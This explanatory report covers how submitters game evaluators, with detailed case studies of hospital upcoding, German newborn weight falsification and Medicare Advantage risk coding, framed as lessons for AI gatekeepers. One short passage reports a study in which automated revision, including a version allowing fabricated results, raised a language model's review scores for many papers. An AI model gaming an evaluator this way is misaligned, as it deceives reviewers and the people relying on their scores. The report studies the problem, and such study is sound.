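# How people and organisations learn to game AI evaluators: lessons from medical billing and strategic classification

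## Scoring rules and the people they score

Many decisions about money, jobs and publication rely on a score. An insurer works out what it owes a hospital from the diagnoses on the bill, a conference ranks papers by its reviewers' marks, and an employer sorts applications by a rating from a screening program. People whose income or standing depends on the score learn what raises it and change what they submit. Health economists call one form of this upcoding, educators call another teaching to the test, and computer scientists study the general problem as strategic classification. The newest cases involve AI gatekeepers, which are AI models, usually language models, that make or strongly influence the decision.

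An *evaluator* is a person, formula or AI system whose score or decision gives something of value to those it judges. A *submitter* is a person or organisation that supplies *reported features*, such as a diagnosis code, an abstract or a list of past jobs, and gains from a better result. These features stand in for an *underlying quality* that is hard or expensive to observe, such as how ill the patient is, how sound the research is or how well the applicant would do the work.

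In 1983 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, stopped paying American hospitals for each service and began to pay a flat rate per stay. The rate depends on the patient's diagnosis-related group (DRG), which is determined by diagnosis, procedure and recorded complications. A secondary diagnosis that counts as a complication can therefore move a stay into a better-paid group. Many private insurers use the same method.

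One such diagnosis is acute posthaemorrhagic anaemia, a shortage of red blood cells after heavy bleeding. In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) tracked it in maternity admissions, using claims hospitals sent to Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers. At hospitals where the diagnosis grew by 30% or more, its share of maternity admissions rose from 4.0% in the second quarter of 2022 to 12.3% in the first quarter of 2025. Blood transfusions, a common treatment, rose from 0.8% to 1.2%. At the remaining hospitals, the diagnosis rose from 7.9% to 8.2%, and transfusions stayed at 1.1%.

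Here the payment formula is the evaluator, the hospital is the submitter, the diagnosis code is the reported feature and the woman's actual condition is the underlying quality. An organisation's role depends on the relationship. Private insurers that run Medicare plans, for example, are submitters in their dealings with the government, because it pays them more for members with more serious diagnoses.

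### Three reasons to record more anaemia

A hospital might triple its anaemia diagnoses for any of three reasons.

When a hospital records anaemia in more women, it might be *gaming*, which means changing what the evaluator sees in order to score better without changing the underlying quality. In that case, the women bleed no more than before, but the hospital now writes anaemia on charts that do not support it. In billing, this is usually called *upcoding*, which means recording a patient under a better-paid or more severe diagnosis than the case warrants.

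The hospital might instead be treating sicker patients, perhaps because it has opened a unit for high-risk pregnancies. This counts as *improvement*, meaning that the underlying quality has changed and the submitter deserves the better score. The word is awkward for a hospital, where the "quality" that earns more money is illness. It fits better when a student learns more mathematics or an author runs a missing experiment. Patients may also become sicker without the hospital doing anything, and the bills will look the same.

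Another possibility is that the patients already had anaemia but nobody recorded it. *Fuller reporting* means recording true facts that people previously left out because nothing depended on them. As with gaming, payments rise while the patients are unchanged, but every added code is true.

*Coding intensity* is the neutral term for what the insurer observes, which is the number and severity of diagnoses recorded for comparable patients, whatever the reason. The dispute over the anaemia figures is about which reason applies, and the parties have money at stake. Wennberg and his co-authors work for the Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers' data company. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) attributes rising intensity largely to an older and sicker hospital population. It cites the case-mix index, a standard measure of how sick patients are, which rose about 5% between 2019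 and 2024. That rise does little to settle the dispute, because the index is an average of DRG payment weights and DRGs depend on the diagnoses that hospitals record, so it would climb under any of the three explanations.

Fuller reporting has better support. In HFMA's *Payer study* (2026), an article from an association of hospital finance professionals, Shawn Stack argues that software is finding conditions that doctors had long under-documented. He adds that many women with postpartum anaemia receive iron or monitoring and never need a transfusion. The coding specialist Cheryl Ericson explains in RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective* that a hospital may report a secondary diagnosis if the condition required clinical evaluation, treatment, a diagnostic procedure, a longer stay or extra nursing, so a transfusion is not necessary. She also concedes that some consultants have pushed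 the boundaries and that some hospitals may over-report this diagnosis.

The starting levels partly support the fuller-reporting explanation. The fast-growing hospitals began at 4.0%, about half the rate elsewhere, so some of their increase could be catching up. But their rate rose past 8%. Catching up with their peers would account for roughly half the rise, and the rest needs a different explanation.

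One insurer audited charts from a hospital system that was among the largest national outliers, where the diagnosis had risen from 2.9% of maternity admissions in 2022 to 23.5% in 2024. Wennberg and colleagues report that the auditors, working with an obstetrician, found fewer than 20% of the cases met established clinical criteria. This is the study's strongest evidence of gaming, though it comes from one extreme hospital system and from the insurer's own auditors. Some of the increase could still reflect fuller reporting. A fifth of 23.5% is 4.7%, which is above the 2022 rate of 2.9%, so the number of genuine cases recorded may have grown even there.

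In *How Do Hospitals Respond to Payment Incentives?*, Gowrisankaran, Joiner and Lin (2016) distinguish between hospitals that inflate bills and hospitals that leave true conditions unrecorded because documenting them costs too much. What an evaluator should do next depends on which problem is larger. If it is inflation, they argue, the remedy may be more enforcement or heavier penalties. If it is documentation costs, making the payment rules more complex creates more distortion, because hospitals with better record systems collect money that others leave unclaimed for the same patients.

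Scientific authors face the same three options. They can reword a paper to please a reviewer, run a new experiment, or report one they had already run but left unreported. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) reserves the term "gaming" for edits aimed solely at an automated review. It tested one version of automated revision that permitted only cosmetic changes and another that allowed fabricated results. Automated revision could raise the overall score a language model gave a paper, and in some set-ups it did so for 36% of 984 papers.

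### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two general statements of the problem date from the mid-1970s, and people now cite both far from their original settings.

Central banks had begun to set targets for the money supply to control inflation, and each picked the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the measures chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, offered as a law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". His paper, available as Goodhart (1984) in *Problems of Monetary Management*, deals with Britain's experience after a change of monetary policy in 1971. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account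 on a central-banking blog, describes the remark as a humorous, throwaway line with no deeper analysis behind it.

The best-known version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern restated the idea this way in 1997, following Keith Hoskin, as McIntyre (2000) notes. Her wording is broader than Goodhart's and drops his "tend to".

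The American psychologist Donald Campbell set out his law in a paper on how governments evaluate social programmes. He presented a version in Hungary in 1974, and the paper appeared in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976). Campbell's law holds that the more heavily a society relies on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt that indicator, and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

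Police clearance rates, the share of crimes solved, illustrate both. Some departments under pressure to raise the rate left complaints unrecorded or recorded them only after solving the case. Worse, a burglar caught in the act could earn a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, probably including some he had not committed. Campbell (2011), a reprint of the paper, also describes contractors in Texarkana who were paid according to pupils' test gains and taught them the answers to specific questions on the final test. Soviet nail factories made the largest nails when their targets were set by weight and the smallest when they were set by number. Campbell called his evidence "predominantly anecdotal" and limited the law, at least at first, to the United States.

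Campbell compared Chicago's elections with its census. The elections had elaborate safeguards and the census had few, yet people trusted the census more. Campbell thought they were right to, because votes decided who got jobs, money and power, whereas until recently nobody had used the census for political decisions.

These laws have held up well as warnings, but they predict little because neither contains a quantity. They can't be used to work out which submitters will game a rule, how large the distortion will be or how long it will take. Manheim and Garrabrant point out in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) that several distinct kinds of failure go by Goodhart's name. John, Caldwell and colleagues add in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2023) that the failure is often only partial, so a measure under pressure may get worse and still be worth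 using.

Goodhart's and Campbell's laws don't predict how much hospitals' records will change under the same payment rule. In the Blue Cross and Blue Shield data, all the hospitals faced payment by DRG. Among the tenth with the biggest jump in complex cases, the share of admissions with a recorded complication rose by 13.1 percentage points in three years, compared with 4.2 points at the other nine-tenths.

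### The adaptation cycle

After an evaluator sets a scoring rule, submitters learn which features raise the score and change their submissions accordingly. The score then carries less information about quality than it did when the evaluator chose the rule. Eventually the evaluator revises the rule, and submitters begin to learn the new one.

Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, document this loop in a US job-training programme that Congress reorganised in 1982. More than 620 local centres ran the training, and the Department of Labor had to judge how much each one raised its trainees' earning power. That requires knowing what the trainees would have earned without the training, which nobody observes. A randomised experiment can estimate it, but one that covered just 16 centres took seven years and cost, by one estimate, over $21 million. So the department counted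 how many trainees had a job on the day they officially left the programme, and gave modestly larger budgets to centres that did well.

Centres had some control over when that day fell, and they began to manipulate graduation dates. The department kept changing its rules on when to record a trainee's employment. Courty and Marschke attribute the centres' advantage to experience, because managers who run a programme every day discover ways to influence the measure that a distant designer cannot foresee. The designer learns of them only by watching what happens after the measure is in place. Their *Dynamics of Performance Measurement Systems* uses a related model to derive the testable prediction that the correlation between a measure and the true goal should change once the measure is in use.

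Officials may also delay revising a scoring rule out of self-interest. As *Goodhart's law* observes, officials who have set a target often want to show that they have met it, so they may not act when they notice manipulation that improves their own results.

Four quantities govern how fast the cycle turns and who drives it.

- **The prize** is what a better score brings, such as the gap between two DRG payments.
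- **The manipulation cost** is what a submitter must spend in money, effort or risk to change a reported feature by a given amount.
- **Knowledge of the rule** determines whether a submitter can find the features worth changing. Hospitals employ specialists for this, and by 2017 the American Academy of Professional Coders had more than 170,000 members.
- **The chance and price of being caught** together set the expected penalty.

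Suppose, with invented figures, that a false complication adds $1,000 to a hospital's bill and costs $50 of staff time to insert. If auditors catch 2% of such entries and the hospital loses $5,000 for each one caught, the expected penalty is $100 and the false entry earns $850 on average. Auditors would have to catch 19% of false entries before the hospital stopped profiting from them. Two hospitals under the same rule can behave differently because one may have cheaper software, better-informed coders or less reason to fear an audit, any of which changes this calculation.

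Harsher penalties may deter true entries as well as false ones. A study by the consultancy Trilliant Health, as summarised by HFMA, suggests that some doctors have under-coded for years partly out of fear of the False Claims Act, the federal law against defrauding the government.

### Why medical bills are a useful record

Researchers can study the cycle unusually closely in medical billing, partly because the rules are public. Medicare's administrators count about a quarter of the more than 73,000 diagnosis codes as complications, and anyone can look up which ones. Researchers therefore know what a hospital stood to gain from each code, but they rarely have comparable information about hiring algorithms.

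Medicare hospital admissions brought in $146 billion in 2018, according to Gowrisankaran and colleagues, so hospitals have good reason to learn how the payment rules work. Price changes also take effect on known dates, so a sudden shift in diagnoses right after one is hard to blame on ageing patients. In the last quarter of 2007, for example, Medicare tightened its definition of a complication. Applied to the same 2006 patients, the new definition would have cut the share who qualified from 77.7% to 40.3%.

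Finally, researchers can check a billed diagnosis against other evidence. A reviewer judging whether a paper is original has no comparable record to check. A bill that lists anaemia also lists any transfusion, and the patient's chart contains blood counts and nursing notes. Federal auditors rely on these records. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Compliance Audit of Specific Diagnosis Codes* (2026), one of a series from the health department's inspector general, examined high-risk codes that Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Alabama had submitted to the government for its members.

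## How hospitals changed diagnoses when prices changed

Medicare's prices have sometimes changed for reasons unrelated to patients' health, and researchers have used those changes to test whether hospitals also changed the diagnoses they recorded. Their findings depend on how Medicare converts a diagnosis into a payment.

### From chart to payment

After a patient goes home, hospital coders read the chart and turn it into diagnosis and procedure codes. They choose one principal diagnosis, the main reason for the stay, and can add up to 24 secondary ones. Software then assigns the stay to a base group, often according to the principal diagnosis, and uses the secondary diagnoses to pick a severity tier within that group. In fiscal year 2019, Medicare had 335 base groups, which the tiers split into 761 DRGs.

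Medicare classes every secondary diagnosis as a major complication, a minor complication or neither. The most serious one generally decides the payment tier, so a single major complication can put a hospital stay in the top tier even if the other 23 secondary diagnoses are trivial.

Each DRG has a weight, which is the average cost of stays in that group divided by the average cost of all stays. Dafny and Dranove (2006), in *Regulatory Exploitation and the Market for Corporate Control*, give the approximate formula:

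payment = base rate × (1 + teaching adjustment) × (1 + low-income adjustment) × DRG weight

The base rate and the two adjustments depend on the hospital, so recoding a patient can change only the weight, which depends on the diagnoses. In 1990, weights ranged from 0.1186 for false labour to 13.4638 for a respiratory illness that required a tracheostomy, a surgical opening in the windpipe.

*Trend Toward More Expensive Inpatient Hospital Stays in Medicare Emerged Before COVID-19* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2021) gives 2019 payments for pneumonia admissions. If a woman's only other diagnosis is high blood pressure, which does not count as a complication, the hospital receives $4,175. An acute flare-up of asthma is a minor complication and raises the payment to $5,691. Acute respiratory failure is a major one and raises it to $8,505, about twice the lowest amount. The base rate is the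 same in all three cases, so the differences come from the weights. If she has both complications and the coder records only the asthma, the hospital receives $2,814 less for the same care.

Medicare recalculates the weights every year from national average costs. When hospitals move milder patients into the top tier, the average cost of that tier falls, and its weight should eventually fall too. A hospital that codes more heavily than its peers still gains, because the lower weight is spread across all hospitals while the hospital alone is paid for its extra top-tier cases.

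### The 1988 rule change

Medicare bases prices on costs, so comparing prices with hospital behaviour can mislead. If a new technique makes heart patients more expensive to treat, the price of heart cases will rise, and an observer could easily conclude that the higher price changed the treatment. The economist Leemore Dafny needed a price change that was not caused by changes in treatment, and she found one in a revision of the coding rules.

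In the 1980s, Medicare had at most two payment tiers for an illness, compared with up to three today. Of the 473 payment groups in use in 1987, 190 came in pairs that covered the same illness. The higher-paid group in each pair was for patients who had complications or were over 69, and the lower-paid group was for everyone else. Analysts then found that complications made patients much more expensive to treat but that age alone hardly did. In 1988 Medicare's administrators dropped the age rule and recalculated the weights used to set prices. Prices rose by an average of 11.3% for the higher-paid groups and fell by an average of 6.2% for the lower-paid ones, although the cost of treating each illness had not changed.

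The three most common pairs show the effect. The last column applies a base rate of $3,165, typical of an urban hospital in 1988, to both years' weights.

| Illness | Weight of higher code, 1987 and 1988 | Weight of lower code, 1987 and 1988 | Extra payment for the higher code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bronchitis and asthma | 0.8446, 0.9804 | 0.7091, 0.7151 | $429, then $840 |
| Irregular heartbeat | 0.8136, 0.8535 | 0.6514, 0.5912 | $513, then $830 |
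| Nutritional and metabolic disorders | 0.8271, 0.9259 | 0.6984, 0.5791 | $407, then $1,098 |

For patients over 69, the incentive changed more than the table suggests. A 75-year-old with an irregular heartbeat used to go into the higher code automatically, so recording a complication earned the hospital nothing extra. From 1988, recording one earned it $830, and if it failed to record one, the weight for her stay fell by 27%.

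Dafny (2005), in *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?*, found that hospitals moved patients into the codes whose prices had risen most. The shift was larger in pairs of codes whose prices had moved further apart. The rule change affected prices for 43% of Medicare admissions, and the recoding brought hospitals an extra $330 million to $425 million a year. The study used a 20% sample of Medicare stays between 1985 and 1991, according to NBER's summary, *How Hospitals Respond to Changes in Medicare Reimbursements* (2011).

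That last detail makes sicker patients an unlikely explanation. An ageing population or a bad winter might raise complications generally, but neither would raise them most in the pairs where the price gap had grown most.

It is much harder to rule out that hospitals were reporting real conditions more fully. Before 1988, listing a 75-year-old's complications in one of these pairs did not raise the payment, so many real complications probably went unrecorded. Dafny and Dranove use "upcoding" more broadly than this report does, for everything from careful documentation of real conditions to manipulation of the chart. Dafny's estimate of $330 million to $425 million is therefore the money that followed the change in coding, whether or not the new codes were accurate.

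Billing data alone cannot show whether hospitals upcoded. Levin, Crespin and colleagues (2024) reviewed the research in *Methodologies to Measure Upcoding in Provider Settings* and found that most studies infer upcoding from coding intensity, without comparing the codes with a gold standard. One such standard is to have independent coders recode the charts without seeing the original bill. When the HHS Office of Inspector General did this for stays in 1985, 20.8% of bills had errors that changed the DRG, and 61.7% of those errors favoured the hospital. Out of every 100 bills, then, about 13 erred in the hospital's favour and 8 against it. Carelessness alone should have split the errors about evenly. The excess of five bills is a sign of bias, but most of the errors would probably have occurred anyway.

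Dafny also checked whether higher prices led hospitals to do more for patients, through longer stays, more operations or more days in intensive care. She found little evidence that they did, except in elective diagnoses, where patients and doctors can choose whether and when to go ahead with treatment. Hospitals did not admit more patients with the better-paid diagnoses either. They seem to have spent the extra money on care for all their patients.

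Later evidence from Germany suggests that hospitals also respond to higher prices by treating more patients, not only by changing codes. In *Price and Income Effects of Hospital Reimbursements*, Bäuml, Dette and Pollmann (2021) analysed all German hospital admissions from 2005 to 2016, more than 160 million in total. When the price of a single DRG rose by 1%, hospitals treated about 0.2% more patients in it. To check that this was not recoding, they counted all the patients in a department together, so that moving a patient between codes would not change the total. When all of a department's prices rose by 1%, it still treated over 0.1% more patients. This may be compatible with Dafny's result, because at the German rate an 11% price rise would bring in roughly 2% more patients, a change that Dafny could have missed in a smaller sample covering only Medicare.

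### For-profit hospitals

Every hospital faced the same new prices in 1988, but for-profit hospitals responded much more strongly. Dafny and Dranove measured each hospital's "room to upcode", the percentage by which its average weight would rise if it coded a complication for every patient in a paired group. The median hospital's room rose from 1.3% in 1987 to 6.3% in 1988, then fell to 5.7% in 1989. At hospitals in for-profit chains, the median fell from 6.0% to 4.8% between 1988 and 1989, twice as large a drop. No hospital could honestly reach zero, because some patients have no complications. But typical operating margins were below 2%, so using even part of this room was worthwhile.

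In *Are For-Profit Hospitals Really Different?*, Silverman and Skinner studied how hospitals chose between two diagnoses for lung disease. Doctors often struggle to distinguish pneumonia from the more serious group that Medicare called respiratory infections, for which it paid about $2,000 more. Between 1989 and 1996, the share of these patients in the most expensive DRG rose by 10 percentage points at hospitals that stayed not-for-profit, 23 points at those that stayed for-profit, and 37 points at those that converted to for-profit ownership.

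The converted hospitals make it less likely that for-profit hospitals simply attract sicker patients, because a hospital usually keeps its neighbourhood when it changes owners. For a closer comparison, Dafny and Dranove matched about 70 hospitals that had joined for-profit systems, mostly by hiring the systems as managers, with similar hospitals that stayed independent. Over four years, room to upcode shrank by 0.9 to 1.0 percentage points more at the hospitals under for-profit management than at the independent ones, a difference worth about $67,000 a year to each hospital. Hospitals that joined not-for-profit systems showed no such effect.

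Selection explains part of the pattern. Between 1989 and 1992, the fifth of independent hospitals with the most room to upcode were more likely than the others to join a for-profit system. The systems' managers may have chosen them for that reason. After 1992, when the federal government cracked down on health care fraud, room to upcode no longer predicted which hospitals would join.

How many complications a hospital codes depends on its skill as well as its willingness. Coding every complication takes trained staff and good software, and consultants' fees could reach millions a year. A chain can spread these costs over many hospitals, so some of its extra codes may reflect fuller reporting. Incentives inside firms also differed, and one for-profit chain based managers' bonuses on how often their hospitals coded complications.

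After 1996 the use of the expensive DRG in lung cases dropped significantly, which Silverman and Skinner attribute to lawsuits and bad publicity. These would not change how many patients had lung infections, so hospitals must have been using discretion in at least some of the diagnoses, which suggests some gaming. Fear of prosecution may also have led hospitals to stop using some accurate codes.

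Not-for-profit hospitals in areas dominated by for-profit ones were almost as likely to upcode as their for-profit competitors, so ownership alone does not explain upcoding. Silverman and Skinner treat the decision to upcode as a trade-off between extra income and harm to the hospital's reputation or the risk of a penalty. A hospital surrounded by others that upcode may be under more pressure to raise income and may expect its own coding to stand out less.

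### German birth weights

An outsider can rarely be sure whether a complication added to a patient's chart is real. A newborn's weight leaves less room for interpretation because it is a single number that someone reads off a scale.

In 2003, Germany switched from paying hospitals by the day for newborn care to DRG payment. The price now depends partly on birth weight, with jumps at eight thresholds between 600 and 2,500 grams. In 2010, hospitals received an average of €27,205 for a surviving baby recorded at 1,499 grams and €13,848 for one recorded at 1,500 grams. *What explains DRG upcoding in neonatology?* (Jürges and Köberlein, 2015) examined about 10 million births from 1996 to 2010 to see what happened around these thresholds.

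In 2008 German hospitals recorded 742 babies between 1,480 and 1,499 grams and only 65 between 1,500 and 1,519 grams, a drop too sharp to be natural. Jürges and Köberlein compared the number of births recorded just under each payment threshold with the number they expected there. They estimated that from 2003 to 2010 hospitals moved at least 12,000 babies into a lower, better-paid weight class and gained about €114 million. The annual number grew from 562 in the first year, when many hospitals had not yet joined the payment system, to 2,012 in the last.

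Gaming seems to explain most of the pile-up, because the usual alternative explanations fit the records poorly. More premature or sicker babies would have raised the numbers on both sides of a payment threshold. Better record-keeping is more plausible, because midwives used to round weights to the nearest 50 or 100 grams, and digital scales would have turned some entries of exactly 1,500 grams into accurate entries of 1,490. But more precise scales would have had the same effect at 1,100, 1,300 and 1,700 grams, where payment does not change, and the records showed no shift there. The introduction of DRGs also did not change the recorded weights of stillborn babies, who need no newborn care and bring no payment for it. The German study is therefore stronger evidence of false entries than anything in the American billing data.

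At the five thresholds from 1,000 grams upwards, staff falsified birth weights more often where more money was at stake. An extra €1,000 of expected payment was associated with a rise of 5 to 6 percentage points in the share of babies moved across a threshold. Much of this association comes from differences between thresholds. When Jürges and Köberlein followed the same threshold over time, the increase was only 1 to 2 points and barely distinguishable from chance. Below 1,000 grams, they found no relationship between money and falsification.

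The distortions also seem to have depended on how easy a threshold was to remember. They were largest at round or familiar numbers, and there was almost none at 875 grams. The thresholds at 1,000 and 1,500 grams also mark the medical categories of "extremely low" and "very low" birth weight, and some heavier babies were already being recorded below them before payment depended on it. Jürges and Köberlein suggest that hospitals may have wanted to report more very small babies, or better survival among them, in national quality surveys. If so, the surveys had already led hospitals to misreport weights, though less than payment later did.

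The staff who recorded birth weights were selective about which ones they lowered. They tended to leave the true weight for babies with a poor chance of survival, for whom the hospital could expect less money, because the payment for a baby who died within the first few days was a flat €3,037 whatever the weight. Among babies of the same recorded weight, staff were more likely to have altered the figure for those who would need longer and costlier care. Jürges and Köberlein interpret this as a sign of conscience, since a false entry is easier to justify when the payment for the true weight would not cover the child's treatment. The selection also means that a falsified weight still carried some information about how much care the baby needed.

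A sharp threshold concentrates gaming in a narrow band. Recording a 1,510-gram baby as 20 grams lighter earned the hospital over €13,000, while doing the same for a 1,700-gram baby earned nothing. If payment instead fell in a straight line from the middle of one weight class to the middle of the next, the same 20 grams would earn about €700 for every baby along the line. The hospital would have much less reason to alter weights near the threshold, but it would have a small incentive to alter every weight.

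Auditors could not go back and check a difference of a few grams, because newborns lose around 10% of their weight in the first few days. The babies seem to have been unaffected. Reif, Wichert and Wuppermann studied all German hospital births from 2005 to 2011 and found that a recorded weight below a payment threshold did not lead to more or better care.

Falsifying a weight costs the payer money, but another threshold in the same payment system could lead hospitals to harm patients. For some babies with significant complications, payment rises by about €20,000 once they have spent more than 120 hours on a ventilator. A hospital can pass that threshold by leaving the machine on for another hour, which raises the risk of serious infection. Jürges and Köberlein had no data to test whether hospitals do this.

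### The growth of severe cases since 2011

The American system has since moved to finer severity tiers. In *Upcoding Linked To Up To Two-Thirds Of Growth In Highest-Intensity Hospital Discharges*, Crespin, Dworsky and colleagues analysed nearly 38 million stays at 553 hospitals in Florida, Kentucky, New York, Washington and Wisconsin. Between 2011 and 2019, discharges in the top tier rose 41%, from 17.2 to 24.2 per 1,000 residents.

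To estimate how much of this growth to expect, the researchers modelled which patients hospitals placed in the top tier in a base year. They used each patient's age, sex, race, insurer, prior health, length of stay and hospital, then applied the base-year pattern to later patients. If hospitals had kept coding as before, the rate would have risen 13%, to 19.4 per 1,000 discharges. The actual rate was 4.8 per 1,000 higher, and this excess made up about two-thirds of the growth. Applied to national spending, the excess was associated with $14.6 billion in hospital payments in 2019, including $5.8 billion from private insurers and $4.6 billion from Medicare.

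Crespin and colleagues, like Dafny, count accurate but more thorough coding as upcoding, so in this report's terms they measured a rise in coding intensity. They treat their estimate as an upper bound because billing data miss some differences in how ill patients are. But the true figure could be higher, because their measure of how ill patients were before admission is itself based on recorded diagnoses. That measure rose by 14% between 2011 and 2015 and by a further 19% between 2016 and 2019. If heavier coding caused some of that rise, their model counted it as illness and set the expected growth too high.

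In Axios' *Hospital billing practices won billions in extra payments, study finds* (2024), the American Hospital Association offered another explanation, that simpler care has moved out of inpatient wards. This would increase the share of remaining inpatients who are severely ill, but it cannot by itself increase the number of severe cases per 1,000 residents, which Crespin and colleagues counted. The association's other objection, that five states may not represent the country, is stronger. Crespin and colleagues' estimates of additional upcoding in 2019 ranged from 3.6% of discharges in New York to 14.5% in Washington, so a national estimate depends heavily on which states are sampled.

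Federal Medicare figures show the same trend. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that the number of top-tier stays rose by almost 20% between the 2014 and 2019 fiscal years, while the total number of Medicare stays fell by 5%. Meanwhile, the average top-tier stay shortened from 6.9 to 6.4 days. Sicker patients usually stay longer, so the inspector general's office concluded that hospitals' billing had probably changed more than their patients had.

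Changes in length of stay don't show whether hospitals relabelled patients or treated a sicker population faster. Average stays shortened by 0.5 days in the top tier, 0.4 in the middle and 0.3 at the bottom, yet the average across all stays fell by only 0.1 days. Relabelling can produce this pattern. If hospitals move the sickest patients from the middle tier to the top, where they are among the least sick, the average falls in both tiers although nobody's stay has changed. Faster treatment of a sicker population can also produce it, because stays shorten within each tier while more patients belong in the tiers with longer stays. The inspector general's office argued that the steady overall average is evidence against faster treatment, but this is true only if patients were not getting sicker, which is the point in dispute.

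Crespin and colleagues partly addressed this problem with two checks. In one, they allowed the relationship between length of stay and severity to vary with a hospital's technology and quality. In the other, they compared each year with the year before, so gradual improvements in treatment had less time to build up. Neither check changed the result much.

The inspector general's office also found that 54% of top-tier stays in 2019 qualified for that tier because of a single diagnosis. Without those diagnoses, Medicare would have paid about $10 billion less. Nearly 30% of top-tier stays were more than a fifth shorter than the norm for their DRG. Most hospitals billed between 13% and 52% of their stays at the top tier, but the highest 5% of hospitals billed between 52% and 79%. Auditors can use these figures to decide where to look, but a short stay with one major complication may be genuine,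 and the office reviewed no charts. It recommended targeted reviews of such stays, but Medicare's administrators did not agree, saying that more work was needed to establish which changes in billing were due to upcoding.

Data on individual diagnoses give some support to the idea that hospitals were reporting existing conditions more fully. Among patients admitted for heart failure, the share with a code for a sudden worsening of chronic diastolic failure, in which the heart does not fill properly, rose from 2.7% in 2016 to 20.6% in 2019. Patients' health cannot have changed that much in three years. Official guidance issued for 2017 explained how to specify the type of heart failure, so many doctors may have begun to name a condition they had previously described in general terms. Electronic records also make such details easier to capture, and the share of hospitals using them rose from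 28% in 2011 to 96% in 2019.

The share of pneumonia patients diagnosed with acute respiratory failure, which added $2,814 to the bill in the earlier example, rose from 9.0% to 16.7% between 2016 and 2019. This rise is harder to interpret because some of these patients may have been sicker than earlier records showed, while others may only have been short of breath. Telling the two groups apart would require reading their charts.

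Crespin and colleagues infer that fraud accounts for a minority of upcoding. They cite an estimate that Medicare's error-testing programme detected about $650 million of fraudulent upcoding a year from 2010 to 2019, well below the $4.6 billion they associate with coding growth in Medicare in 2019. The comparison is only a rough guide to fraud's share, because a reviewer who checks a bill against a chart will miss a false entry if the chart contains the same falsehood, as it did for the German babies.

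## How insurers raised their members' risk scores

More than half of the people eligible for Medicare now get their cover through a private insurer. In this part of the programme, called Medicare Advantage, the government pays the insurer a yearly amount for each member, and the insurer pays the doctors and hospitals. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), an annual review by the commission that advises Congress on Medicare payment, puts membership in 2025 at about 34.9 million and the government's payments at $537 billion.

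If the government paid the same amount for everyone, insurers would profit by avoiding sick people. An insurer that received $12,000 for every member would make money on a healthy 66-year-old and lose money on one with heart failure, and it could choose benefits that attracted healthy people and put off sick ones. Between 2004 and 2007, Medicare phased in risk adjustment, which pays insurers more for members who are expected to cost more. This reduced insurers' losses on sick members, but it also gave them a reason to record more illness.

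### From diagnoses to a payment

The government pays the insurer a base amount multiplied by the member's risk score. The base amount is roughly what an average person in traditional Medicare costs in the member's county. The score is a sum of coefficients, one for the member's age and sex and one for each group of related conditions in the previous year's records. Medicare's administrators estimate the coefficients from people in traditional Medicare, by calculating how much more people with each condition cost than otherwise similar people without it. They scale the results so the average score is 1.

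Each condition counts once a year, so a second diabetes claim in the same year doesn't raise the member's score. But even a lifelong condition drops out of next year's score if no clinician records it this year.

*Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, applies the 2026 formula to a 73-year-old man with diabetes and heart failure, whose insurer receives a base amount of $12,000. In one version of the example, the insurer also reviews his medical records and finds that he meets the definition of morbid obesity.

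| | Without the added diagnosis | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Man aged 70 to 74 | 0.396 | 0.396 |
| Diabetes with chronic complications | 0.166 | 0.166 |
| Heart failure | 0.360 | 0.360 |
| Diabetes and heart failure together | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| Morbid obesity | none | 0.186 |
| Total | 1.034 | 1.220 |
| Score after two adjustments | 0.912 | 1.076 |
| Payment for the year | $10,943 | $12,911 |

KFF prints 0.336 for heart failure, but its totals add up only with 0.360. The adjustments divide the total by 1.067, to keep the average score at 1 as recorded illness rises, and then subtract 5.9%, as Congress requires because private plans code more heavily. The extra diagnosis brings the insurer $1,968 (18%) more for a man whose health and treatment are the same in both columns.

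### Why a true diagnosis can cause an overpayment

The man in KFF's example is obese, so recording his obesity makes his record more complete. Having the government pay for it is still a problem because the coefficients come from traditional Medicare, where doctors mostly earn their fees by procedure and have little reason to list every condition. *Exposure to the new Medicare Advantage risk adjustment model varies across insurers* identifies the method's underlying assumption, which is that a private plan's member with a given set of diagnoses is as healthy as a person in traditional Medicare with the same set.

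Suppose ten people are in traditional Medicare (the figures here are invented). Eight are healthy and cost $10,000 a year each, and two have diabetes and cost $13,000 each. Their doctors record only one of the diabetes cases. The person with the recorded case costs $13,000, while the other nine cost $10,333 on average, because one of them has unrecorded diabetes. The formula therefore sets a price of $13,000 with the diagnosis and $10,333 without it. At those prices, the total for the ten people is $106,000, which is exactly what they cost.

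Now suppose an identical group of ten people joins a private plan and the insurer records both cases of diabetes. Under the formula, the insurer receives $13,000 for each of the two diabetics and $10,333 for each of the other eight, about $108,667 in all, but their care still costs $106,000. The insurer gains because the price for people without the diagnosis includes some of the cost of unrecorded diabetes, and it collects that price for eight people as well as the full price for each diabetic. Both diagnoses are correct, so an auditor who compared the codes with the charts would find nothing wrong.

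### Separating coding from selection

Different people choose private plans and traditional Medicare, so comparing the two groups' average risk scores does not show how much of the difference comes from coding. In 2006 the average county had a mean score of 0.898 in private plans and 1.007 in traditional Medicare. Healthier people were joining private plans, and their lower scores could have hidden the effect of heavier coding.

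Geruso and Layton (2015), in *Upcoding*, solved this problem by looking at the average score of everyone in a county, whichever type of cover they had. If both types record illness in the same way, people who switch take their scores with them and the county average stays the same, however healthy the switchers are. If private plans record more, the average rises as their share of the market grows. In the simplest version of the model,

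average county score = score if everyone were in traditional Medicare + (coding difference × share in private plans)

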